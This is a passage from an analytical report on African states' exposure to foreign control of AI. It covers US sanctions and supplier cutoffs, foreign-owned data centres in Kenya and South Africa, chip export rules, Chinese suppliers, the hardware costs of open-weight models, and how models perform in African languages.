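Sudan has the longest experience of losing access to American technology. The United States imposed a trade embargo in November 1997, citing the government's support for terrorism and its human rights record. The embargo covered services as well as goods, so American companies blocked Sudanese users from many app stores, paid programs and websites. In January 2014, for example, the education company Coursera closed its online courses to students in Sudan.

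The US Treasury exempted free chat and email programs from its embargo on Sudan in 2010, and extended the exemption in 2015 to phones, computers and paid software for personal communication. It acted partly because the embargo was unintentionally keeping ordinary people from communicating. The embargo ended in October 2017, after the United States had made its removal depend on progress in five areas, including counterterrorism and access for aid workers. The United States was clearly using economic restrictions to change an African government's policies, but software was a small part of those restrictions, and the policies had nothing to do with technology.

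Sanctions can also apply to a single person. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft said that it had never suspended services to the court itself and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Its statement does not make clear whether Microsoft or the court closed the account.

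The sanctions also affected Africa. The Associated Press quoted a lawyer for an American prosecutor as saying the sanctions had halted the court's investigation in Sudan. The United States later sanctioned judges from Uganda and Benin and a deputy prosecutor from Senegal.

A supplier can also cut off a customer when its own government has not asked it to. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and Teams accounts. Nayara said that it had received no notice, that neither US nor Indian law required the cutoff, and that it had lost access to its own data. It sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July.

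The court had not yet ruled, but the case was probably part of the reason service returned quickly. Microsoft has offices, staff and many customers in India. An African court could put similar pressure on a supplier with a local subsidiary, though the supplier would have less business to lose. A lawsuit in Nairobi would not have helped against the June 2026 order, because Anthropic could not have restored Fable 5 to Kenyans without breaking American law.

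In September 2025 Microsoft chose to disable some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian and two partner outlets had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company told Israeli officials of its decision a few days in advance. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere before the services were disabled.

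Many people would consider this a good use of a supplier's power. It also shows that a company can withdraw service from part of a state's security forces, even those of a close American ally, under a rule the company wrote itself. An African police force that relies on a foreign cloud could lose service in the same way, even if its own courts approve of what it does.

| Case | Who decided | Legal basis | Notice to users | Duration | Remedy |
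|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American software in Sudan | US government; companies chose how to comply | Trade embargo | Varied by company | 20 years, with exemptions from 2010 | US exemptions, then the end of the embargo |
| International Criminal Court prosecutor's email, 2025 | US government imposed the sanctions; unclear who closed the account | Sanctions on one person | Unclear | Open-ended | A Swiss email service |
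| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | About a week | Lawsuit in India |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Terms of service | A few days | Open-ended | Moving the data elsewhere |
| Companies with Chinese owners, 2025 | Anthropic | Terms of service | None | Still in force | Another supplier |
| OpenClaw users, 2026 | Anthropic | Subscription terms | Less than a day | Open-ended | Another tool or model |
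| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government; Anthropic extended the cutoff to Americans | Export control | None | 19 days | Talks between Anthropic and the government |

### How likely another cutoff is

No supplier or supplier's home government is known to have withdrawn AI from an African state to make it change its AI rules. In most of the cases above, the people who lost service had done nothing to provoke it. Sudanese students did not cause the embargo, and the developer in Cape Town had no part in the dispute over Fable 5. Staying on good terms with Washington would therefore protect an African state from only some cutoffs.

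The lack of a targeted case is weak evidence that one won't happen. Few African states have yet enforced AI rules that a foreign company would find costly, so there has been little to retaliate against. A threat that works may also never become public. The closest thing to a precedent came in August 2025, when President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on all countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, and to restrict exports of American technology and chips to them.

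In the roughly four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the US government is known to have ordered a supplier to withdraw a hosted model once. One case is too few to estimate the risk precisely. If such orders come at random and at a steady average rate, a rough 95% confidence interval for the chance of at least one order in a given year is about 0.6% to 75%.

In the earlier example of a health ministry, owning a data centre became cheaper once the yearly risk reached about 11% or 33%, depending on the backup. Both thresholds are well inside this range, so the record is too imprecise to show whether the ministry should build one.

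The June order was also milder than the three-month cutoff in that example. No known order has taken down all of a major supplier's models at once. But even if the risk of such an order were 50% a year, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of four years passing without one.

The 54 African states have gone four years without a targeted cutoff, which makes 216 state-years. These are not independent tests of the risk, because one decision in Washington can affect all 54 states at once. If they were independent, the yearly risk for any one state would probably be below 1.4%. The risk also probably rises over time as models become more useful for hacking and governments give them more attention.

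The cases give more consistent evidence about how much warning users get than about how often cutoffs happen. Where the length of notice is known, users got a few days at most, and often none. A ministry can plan for short notice without knowing how likely a cutoff is. In the same example, manuals and drills cost $200,000 a year and save $12 million in disruption if a cutoff happens, so they are worth paying for if the chance of a cutoff in a given year is above about 1.7%.

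## Whether data centres in Africa remove foreign control

A data centre in Africa can still be foreign-owned and subject to foreign law. Cape Town has had an Amazon cloud region since 2020, but the developer there still lost access to Fable 5 in June because the US order applied to Anthropic and its model, regardless of where the servers were.

### Local buildings with foreign owners

The American company Digital Realty is investing $80 million in a new data centre in Nairobi (Bwire, 2026, *Digital Realty Invests $80 Million in Nairobi Data Center*). Digital Realty mostly rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. A Kenyan bank with servers there would have an American landlord that could cut power to the servers but ordinarily could not read the data on them.

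Konza, a technology city that the Kenyan government is building, will host servers owned by Amazon. *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the state authority in charge signed an agreement with Amazon's cloud business in August 2026 that includes an "Outpost" on the site. An Outpost is a rack of servers that Amazon owns, monitors and updates remotely. It needs a network link to one of Amazon's cloud regions. If the link fails, programs already running on the rack continue, but the customer can't start new ones through Amazon's controls. An undersea cable break could therefore disrupt a server even if it is on Kenyan state land.

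The largest project planned for Kenya, at Olkaria in the Rift Valley, would have divided control among three companies. Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) describes a site owned by KenGen, the state-controlled electricity company, with G42 of Abu Dhabi leading on infrastructure and Microsoft providing the cloud platform. G42 also depends on American permission for advanced chips at home, because a July 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) still requires licences to send them to the United Arab Emirates, except for government agencies and approved companies.

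A host government can regulate a data centre built on its territory. In 2021 Africa Data Centres, a sister company of the telecoms operator Liquid, added four diesel generators at a South African site, which took the site's backup power above 10 megawatts. The company needed environmental authorisation to exceed that level but did not have it. It had to apply retroactively and risked a fine of up to 5 million rand, according to the University of Cape Town's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa's AI factories*.

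### Why the Olkaria project stalled

Microsoft and G42 announced the $1 billion Olkaria data centre in May 2024, during Kenyan President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. It was to run on geothermal power and host a Microsoft cloud region for East Africa, starting at about 100 MW and later growing to 1,000 MW. The companies planned to open it by May 2026 but had not broken ground by September 2025.

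Electricity supply is one of two explanations that people involved have given for why Microsoft's planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya has not gone ahead. Ruto told a meeting in Nairobi in spring 2026 that the centre would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity of around 3,000 MW, and that Kenya would have to "shut off power for half the country" to run it, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). His figure is for the centre at its planned final size. The first stage would have needed only about 3% of installed capacity.

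A shortage of 1,000 MW doesn't explain why nobody started on the first 100 MW, though even that would not be easy for Kenya to add. Kamau reports in *Menengai geothermal plants deliver 70MW to Kenya's grid* that two geothermal plants at Menengai have begun supplying a combined 70 MW after nearly a decade of delays.

The other explanation is money. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Microsoft and G42 had asked the Kenyan government to guarantee that public bodies would buy a fixed amount of computing capacity each year, and that the government would not commit to as much as the companies wanted. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* summarises the Bloomberg report. Unnamed Kenyan officials told Semafor that the National Treasury had withheld approval for the project's funding in 2025.

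The payment dispute looks like the more immediate cause, because it would have stopped even the first stage and the Treasury's refusal came months before Ruto's remarks. Ruto also had a reason to emphasise power, because he was using the project to justify a plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure. The two problems may well have reinforced each other, since a finance ministry has little reason to guarantee purchases from a data centre that may not have enough electricity.

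A purchase guarantee protects the investor against the risk of idle chips, so Kenya would have taken on much of that risk without owning the data centre. In April 2026, Microsoft committed $329 million to expanding its data centres in South Africa, where it already had customers, and did not need a new guarantee of this kind to do so.

Nobody has formally cancelled Microsoft's Olkaria data centre project. *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that John Tanui, a senior Kenyan official, said in May that the project was still active but might shrink. In August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described it as suspended. In September, Microsoft put Angela Nganga, a government relations specialist, in charge of East Africa. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called Olkaria the company's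 most stalled African project.

Other investors are trying to avoid the same problems. The Greek company Amaco Energy Group has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would not use the national grid, according to Whitehead's *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (2026). Experts quoted in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) recommend building smaller centres. Airtel Africa's subsidiary Nxtra began building one, a 44 MW site at Tatu City near Nairobi, in September 2025 and planned to finish it in 2026. Airtel Africa's controlling shareholder is Indian, so this centre too would be in Kenya but foreign-owned.

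### What Cassava has installed

The most advanced attempt at African ownership is in Cape Town, where Cassava Technologies, a telecoms and data-centre group founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, is building what it calls an "AI factory" with Nvidia GPUs. Cassava is not purely African, since its headquarters is in London and its shareholders include Google and the US government's development finance agency.

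Cassava's announcements differ on the number of GPUs. In early 2025, Cassava planned to have 3,000 in South Africa by June of that year and 12,000 across the continent within three to four years, TechCentral reported. In November 2025, Masiyiwa told a conference that all 12,000, intended for five sites, were "already here" in Cape Town and being installed, according to ITWeb (2025). ITWeb Brainstorm, covering the same speech, gave Cape Town's share as 3,000. In March 2026, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*, the company was installing the system in South Africa and planned to do the same in Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco.

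A better source is TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers by measured performance. In June 2026 it ranked Cassava's Cape Town machine 36th in the world. The entry lists 285,696 processing cores but not the number of GPUs. Each server of this model has two 48-core processors and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, and TOP500 counts each GPU as 132 cores. That makes 1,152 cores per server, so the machine has 248 servers and 1,984 GPUs.

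Cassava may have other GPUs that it did not include in the test, so 1,984 is a minimum. That is about two-thirds of the 3,000 planned for Cape Town, a sixth of the 12,000, and about 13 times the number in all the public machines in five African countries described earlier. Cassava delivered late and delivered less than Masiyiwa's speech suggested, but it has built a large AI machine in Africa, while Microsoft and G42 have not built one at Olkaria.

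### What the chips cost and who might pay

Comparisons between GPU prices and African incomes can mislead because they use different chips. GSMA puts the price of a GPU at 75% of Kenya's GDP per person, which is about $2,200, so the GPU would sell for roughly $1,650. That is the price of a good gaming card, which a student could use but companies don't install in large data centres. TechCentral gives a price of $45,000 to $60,000 for each GPU in Cassava's plan, or 20 to 27 times Kenya's GDP per person. This is higher than the usual quote of $25,000 to $40,000 for an H100, perhaps because it includes part of the server.

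Because companies and ministries buy GPUs, it is more useful to compare GPU prices with other public spending on AI than with income per person. One of Cassava's GPUs costs about as much as the $50,000 per clinic that OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have committed to their African health programme. At TechCentral's prices, the 1,984 GPUs in Cape Town would cost $89 million to $119 million, and all 12,000 would cost $540 million to $720 million.

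If the Africa AI Fund reached its $60 billion target, it could easily pay for that, since even the higher figure is only 1.2% of the total. The Kigali declaration expects the money to come from governments, private investors and philanthropists, but no contributor appears to have publicly reported a payment into the fund. A government planning a data centre should therefore not include the fund in its budget yet.

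### How US export law continues to apply to a chip

Even if a Kenyan company raises the money to buy 1,000 Nvidia GPUs, US export controls can still apply to the chips in several ways after they reach Nairobi.

Being made in Taiwan does not exempt the chips from US export controls. Under the foreign direct product rule, these controls cover an advanced chip made abroad if its production relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that this rule applies worldwide for advanced chips.

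Reselling the chips can also require American permission. US law treats it as a "reexport" if the Kenyan company ships them to Sudan, and as an "in-country transfer" if it sells them to another company in Nairobi. The rules also depend on where the buyer's parent company is based. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that subsidiaries of companies with headquarters in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese-owned data centre in Zambia therefore needs a licence for these chips, even though Zambia is not under an embargo.

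American officials need Kenya's help to seize a server in Nairobi. Their power comes mainly from controlling future supply, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security can put a company on a list that makes it illegal to send that company American technology without a licence. Any business that expects to buy new chips every few years has good reason to obey.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* divided countries into three groups. A group of close American allies, none of them African (JD Supra, 2025), could buy chips fairly freely. Countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusals. Most African states were in the middle group, where each country could import only a limited number of chips.

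The rule set these limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit for most countries in the middle group was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

Few African countries would have come near their national GPU limit. If the estimate of 15,000 GPUs in all of Africa is right, each country's limit was more than three times the continent's stock. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year did not count towards the limit. The rule's different conditions for American and African owners mattered more. American cloud companies could qualify for a general authorisation to build in many countries without counting towards the national limits, whereas an African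 competitor would have had to share its country's limit or apply for its own authorisation. The rule would therefore have made it harder for African companies to build their own large data centres than for Microsoft to build them in Africa.

It also required licences to export the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. An American company might therefore have needed its government's permission to install its best model in a Kenyan data centre.

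Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the industry and American allies. But it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that for 18 months, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The rule that rescinded it also created new controls, which took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing over the internet was not an export.

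An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Computing for shopping and social media recommendations is exempt. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives data centres that already serve such companies at this scale 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about these existing arrangements contestable.

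The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. The H200s in Cape Town have the same TPP as H100s, so Cassava's 1,984 GPUs amount to about 31 million TPP, or 2.6 times the threshold. Cassava could rent up to about 760 of them, or 38%, to Chinese companies without a licence. The allowance would not grow if Cassava expanded, because BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. If Cassava linked all five of its planned sites, 760 GPUs would be about 6% of their 12,000 GPUs.

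The rule restores the 2023 licence requirements for sending advanced chips to countries in three of the groups listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). It is aimed mainly at China, but D:5 also includes eight African states.

| African state | Relevant groups |
|---|---|
| Libya | D:1, D:4 and D:5 |
| Egypt | D:4 |
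| Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Zimbabwe | D:5 |

Egypt matters most for current plans because Cassava wants to build there and the Egyptian government has been preparing an agreement with Nvidia. Both would normally need an American licence for the chips. Under the 2023 version of the US export rules, officials were to presume approval for countries like Egypt and refusal for those under an arms embargo, so Egypt's problem is probably delay and uncertainty more than a ban. Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Morocco are outside the three country groups covered by the licence requirement, so ordinary buyers there generally don't need a licence.

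Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo would not avoid the restrictions by sharing a data centre with a neighbour. Cassava would need a licence to rent 800 of the GPUs in Cape Town to a Zimbabwean company, just as it would for a Chinese company. The same is true even of Econet Wireless Zimbabwe, which Masiyiwa also founded. Few companies in either country need that much computing today, but a shared African data centre is supposed to serve large users too.

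A country's position on the list can change for reasons unrelated to AI. The State Department ended its arms embargo on Ethiopia in 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *From Denial To Due Diligence* (2026), and Ethiopia is no longer in D:5.

The most worrying US export rule for advocates of African ownership applies to five countries outside Africa. The US Bureau of Industry and Security now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thinks buyers there might pass them on to others. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so a Brazilian company needs a licence to buy chips that Amazon can install in Brazil without one. The US commerce secretary can add more countries. If Kenya were added, owning a data centre would leave Kenyans more exposed to US government decisions than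 renting from an American company would.

BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. This is an explicit threat meant to make governments police their data centres for Washington, but it concerns access by China and other embargoed countries, not how African states regulate AI.

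### What happens when something goes wrong

A local data centre helps with some problems much more than others. Suppose the Kenyan nurse's app ran on a model hosted in Nairobi. The table compares two possible owners.

| Event | American-owned centre in Nairobi | African-owned centre in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea cables break | Service continues if everything it needs, including logins, is in Kenya | The same |
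| US government suspends an American company's closed model | Service stops | Service stops |
| US government demands patients' data | The owner may have to comply under the US CLOUD Act | Harder to obtain, unless the owner also does business in the United States |
| US government requires licences for new chips | The owner may be exempt, as in Brazil | The owner has to apply |
| GPUs break down | The owner can probably send spares from elsewhere | The owner depends on new deliveries or its own spares |
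| Kenya's power grid fails | Diesel generators take over, if they work and have fuel | The same |

When four undersea internet cables broke off Côte d'Ivoire in March 2024, a hospital whose records and AI tools were both on local servers could have kept using them. A local server would also respond faster than one abroad. However, moving hosting to Nairobi can increase the risk of power failures, because the grid is usually more reliable in Ireland or Virginia.

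Ownership makes the biggest difference if a foreign government stops the supply of chips. When the US government suspended Fable 5, users lost access within hours. By contrast, a ban on chip sales to Kenya would not switch off GPUs already in Nairobi, and Nvidia has said its chips contain no kill switch. If a data centre there ran a model it was free to keep on its own machines, such as an open-weight one, the service would get worse gradually as the chips failed.

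A data centre that cannot replace its GPUs loses capacity at a rate that depends on how often they fail. While training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days from faults in the GPUs or their memory, equivalent to about 8% of the chips per year. Many of those faults probably did not require a new chip, so the replacement rate would probably be lower. Even at 8% per year, a centre with no spares would have about 78% of its GPUs after three years.

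A data centre could lose software updates too. Drivers, security fixes and the programs that run models on Nvidia's chips come largely from Nvidia, and the November rule also covers software associated with the chips. Without updates, a data centre could keep running the old versions, but it would become easier to hack and eventually unable to run newer models.

An African owner can prepare for some of this. A centre with 100 GPUs could keep 16 spares, which would cover two years of failures at Meta's rate and cost about $0.7 million to $1 million at TechCentral's prices. It would also need engineers who could install them without Nvidia's help.

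## Whether Chinese suppliers and open-weight models offer a way out

An African state that worries about American control over AI could buy from China as well, or it could download a model and keep it. These options protect against different things, though people often treat them as one because many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. Someone in Addis Ababa who uses DeepSeek's app depends on a Chinese company's servers, much as a ChatGPT user depends on OpenAI's. A team in Kampala that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own machine can keep using it whatever the developer does.

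### What Chinese companies supply

Chinese companies play a larger part in Africa's networks than in its cloud services. A widely repeated estimate from around 2019 is that Huawei built about 70% of the continent's 4G networks. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Huawei also built a data centre at Konza with a Chinese loan, that the Kenyan government uses it, and that the payment system M-Pesa runs on Huawei technology. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). Chinese companies also finance ten times more new generating capacity in Africa than the United States does, according to an estimate Okolo cites.

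Estimates of chatbot use are less certain. The Financial Gazette's *Microsoft pushes for Africa AI adoption in challenge to DeepSeek* (2026) puts DeepSeek's share at roughly 11% to 14% in many African countries and as much as 20% in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* puts Ethiopia and Zimbabwe in the 11% to 14% range too. Both articles rely on Microsoft (2026), which estimates AI use from data on its own products and competes with DeepSeek. Euronews (2026) reports that DeepSeek is the default chatbot on phones from companies such as Huawei, so some of its users may not have chosen it.

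China also offers African governments help with AI. In July 2026 its weather agency gave Djibouti an upgraded version of MAZU, an early-warning system, and it plans to extend MAZU to 30 countries over five years, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). Chinese companies give African developers free computing credits and engineering help, according to CRI Online's *非洲的开发者们更愿意使用中国AI模型* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and have little reason to mention drawbacks. Free Chinese credits can tie a developer to a supplier, as free American credits can.

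### The African Union headquarters and Huawei's surveillance systems

In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent their contents to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for the building, which opened in 2012, and Huawei had supplied much of its computing equipment. According to Le Monde's unnamed sources, technicians noticed in January 2017 that data traffic peaked between midnight and 2 am, when the offices were almost empty. The African Union then bought its own servers and declined China's offer to configure them.

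China's ambassador called the story absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who headed the African Union Commission, also denied it, and Huawei said any leak had not come from its technology. The African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei in 2019.

Nobody has published the traffic records, so outsiders can't settle the matter. The denials are weak evidence, because the African Union had reason to avoid a quarrel with a major donor. Reuters reported in December 2020, citing an internal memo, that suspected Chinese hackers had been copying footage from the African Union's security cameras. China denied that too. Western governments have also spied on African leaders. Le Monde reported in 2016, based on documents Edward Snowden leaked, that British intelligence had intercepted some of their communications.

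Huawei has also been accused of helping African governments spy on their opponents. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees in Uganda had helped security officials get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. The police used the messages to stop his planned rallies and arrest him and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, according to the report, Huawei employees helped the government locate opposition bloggers and get into their phones and Facebook pages.

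Huawei rejected the allegations and said its own investigation had found no such activity. The Journal found no evidence that executives in China knew about the activity, or that Huawei's equipment was especially suited to it. But a spokesman for Zambia's ruling party confirmed to the newspaper that Huawei technicians were helping to track down people behind opposition news sites.

Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police also bought a network of facial-recognition street cameras from Huawei and claimed it had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. In these cases the foreign company added to the state's power over its citizens. A government that wants this kind of help may see that as a reason to buy from Huawei. African ownership of the equipment would not protect Bobi Wine.

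### Political controls in Chinese models

China requires public AI services to follow its political line, and this affects the models themselves. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The department has an interest in selling American AI, but others have found similar controls.

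These controls would seldom affect an answer about a drug dose. They matter more for a school history tutor, or for a journalist who asks about African debts to China. They can also have odd side effects. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 on non-political programming tasks. The model wrote insecure code 19% of the time, but 27% when the request mentioned that the system was for a customer in Tibet.

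Users of DeepSeek's app cannot change which questions it avoids, but anyone with the model's weights (its trained parameters) can try to. The American company Perplexity did this in February 2025, when it released a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 that answered questions the original avoided.

### Whether a second supplier strengthens the buyer

In the bargaining example, a ministry got a lower price because it could have gone to another supplier. Chinese competition seems to push prices down in practice too. Microsoft's president for the Middle East and Africa, Naim Yazbeck, told The Financial Gazette that "Chinese technology is active in Africa and our job is to compete", while promoting a programme meant to stop cost from being a barrier to AI training. Xinhua reports that Curacel, a Nigerian insurance technology company, uses both Chinese and Western models and found that the Chinese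 ones gave comparable results on high-volume tasks at lower cost.

A Chinese supplier also makes a total cutoff less likely, since Washington and Beijing rarely act together. If each of two suppliers had a 10% chance per year of a three-month cutoff, and the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both at once would be about 0.4% a year. The benefit depends on having the second service tested and ready.

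The two risks are less independent if either government penalises customers of the other country's companies. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break US export controls. China replied that anyone who helped enforce the American measure could be breaking Chinese law. In theory, an African data centre could have been in trouble with the US for buying Huawei chips or with China for removing them. Under the November 2026 rule, an African data centre that rents a lot of computing to Chinese companies may also need an American licence for its Nvidia chips.

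Companies have already had to choose between Chinese and American suppliers. In 2024 G42, Microsoft's partner in the stalled Kenyan project, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of a deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company.

A political dispute can threaten a country's chip supply, as happened to South Africa. Its government told Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria, a demand Taiwan blamed on Chinese pressure. In September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, but suspended them two days later after South Africa asked for talks.

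Zhang reports that John Tanui, the senior Kenyan official, told the New York Times that African countries want to use both American and Chinese technology. This is easier for small purchases than for large ones. US officials are unlikely to care which model a Nigerian insurer uses to sort claims, but the American and Chinese governments both pay attention to the choice of chips for a national data centre. Agwaibor's *Africa's AI sovereignty problem is really an energy problem* describes the choice as one between "two different foreign leverage arrangements". A state that buys from both countries gets some protection from each, as long as neither can force it to give up the other.

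### What survives a cutoff

A developer can't switch off an open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded, but the ministry also needs the legal right to keep using it. Alibaba released its Qwen 3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which it can't revoke for users who follow the terms. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, released Kimi K3 under its own licence, which a ministry's lawyers should read before the ministry uses the model.

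Open weights also make it easier to change hosts. If a company stops hosting an open-weight model, another can host the same weights and get essentially the same answers, so a clinic would not have to test a new model, as it would if it lost access to a closed one. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, customers could go to other hosts.

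The developer of an open-weight model can withhold the weights of its next version. A state can keep running the version it has, but that model will lack information about, for example, a drug approved after its training unless someone supplies it. The software that runs the model also needs security fixes, and the GPUs need replacing. Open weights therefore give a state time to find another supplier, but an ageing model becomes a worse substitute each year if competing models keep improving.

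### The hardware needed to run a model

A model has to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one, plus working memory for the conversations in progress.

Sunflower, a Ugandan model based on Qwen 3, has a version with 14 billion parameters, which take up 28 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. The model also needs about 0.16 megabytes of working memory for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Twenty simultaneous conversations of 4,000 tokens each need another 13 GB, and the total of 41 GB fits on a single H100, which has 80 GB. Developers can also compress the parameters to about half a byte each, with some loss of quality, so that a good gaming graphics card can run the model for one user.

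Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. With most of them compressed to half a byte each, the model still takes up about 1,560 GB, according to Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company. It uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, which makes it faster, but all 2.8 trillion still have to be in memory. Allowing 20% for working memory brings the total to about 1,870 GB. That would take 14 of the H200s in Cassava's Cape Town machine, or 16 in practice, because they come in servers of eight.

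| | Sunflower 14B, compressed | Sunflower 14B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 14 billion | 14 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Memory for parameters | 7 GB | 28 GB | 1,560 GB |
| Working memory | 0.7 GB | 13 GB | 310 GB (assumed) |
| GPUs | One gaming card | One H100 | 16 H200s |
| Rough cost of GPUs | $1,650 | $45,000 to $60,000 | $720,000 to $960,000 |

These costs are based on the GPU prices given earlier and exclude the building, staff and spare parts. Two H200 servers use about 20 kilowatts at full load, which costs about $35,000 a year at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

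For most users, renting is cheaper than owning GPUs. Thunder Compute gives the price of hosted Kimi K3 as $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received, so an exchange with a 500-token question and a 500-token answer costs 0.9 cents. Sixteen GPUs that last four years cost about $245,000 a year including electricity. A ministry would need about 75,000 exchanges a day before owning them became cheaper. A single clinic would never reach that number, but a national health service might.

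In a much more favourable example reported by Xinhua, Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons spent about $25,000 on JibuDocs, a legal search tool that uses a Chinese model adapted with a million legal files. Simons estimates that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost over $1 million. But at $3 per million tokens, reading a million ten-page files once would cost about $20,000, so Simons must have assumed much longer files, a higher price, or a model that reads the files many times. Running a model locally saves the most money when the workload is large and repetitive.

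A government can store the weights of Kimi K3, without running them, on a disk that costs a few hundred dollars at most. Downloading them at 100 megabits per second takes about a day and a half. The government could then agree in advance with a data centre in another African country to run the model in an emergency. In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes as the largest open-weight model in the world.

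### How well open-weight models handle African languages

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by more in African languages than in English. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares models from 2025 and earlier on seven tasks. In English, Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B scored 79.5 and OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 scored 81.0. Across 14 African languages, Gemma averaged 52.6 and GPT-4.1 averaged 67.0. A ministry that chooses an open-weight model based on its English results could find that it performs much worse in African languages.

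Other tests also put closed models ahead. *IrokoBench*, a 2025 test of reasoning and knowledge in 17 African languages, found that the best open-weight model's score was only 63% of GPT-4o's. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models translate Bible verses in 43 Ghanaian languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, but no model was both accurate and consistent enough to rely on. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on safe and harmful requests in ten African languages. It scored each answer for safety, cultural understanding and language quality, and the table gives the average of the three.

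| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Open score as share of closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IrokoBench* | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 27B | 63% |
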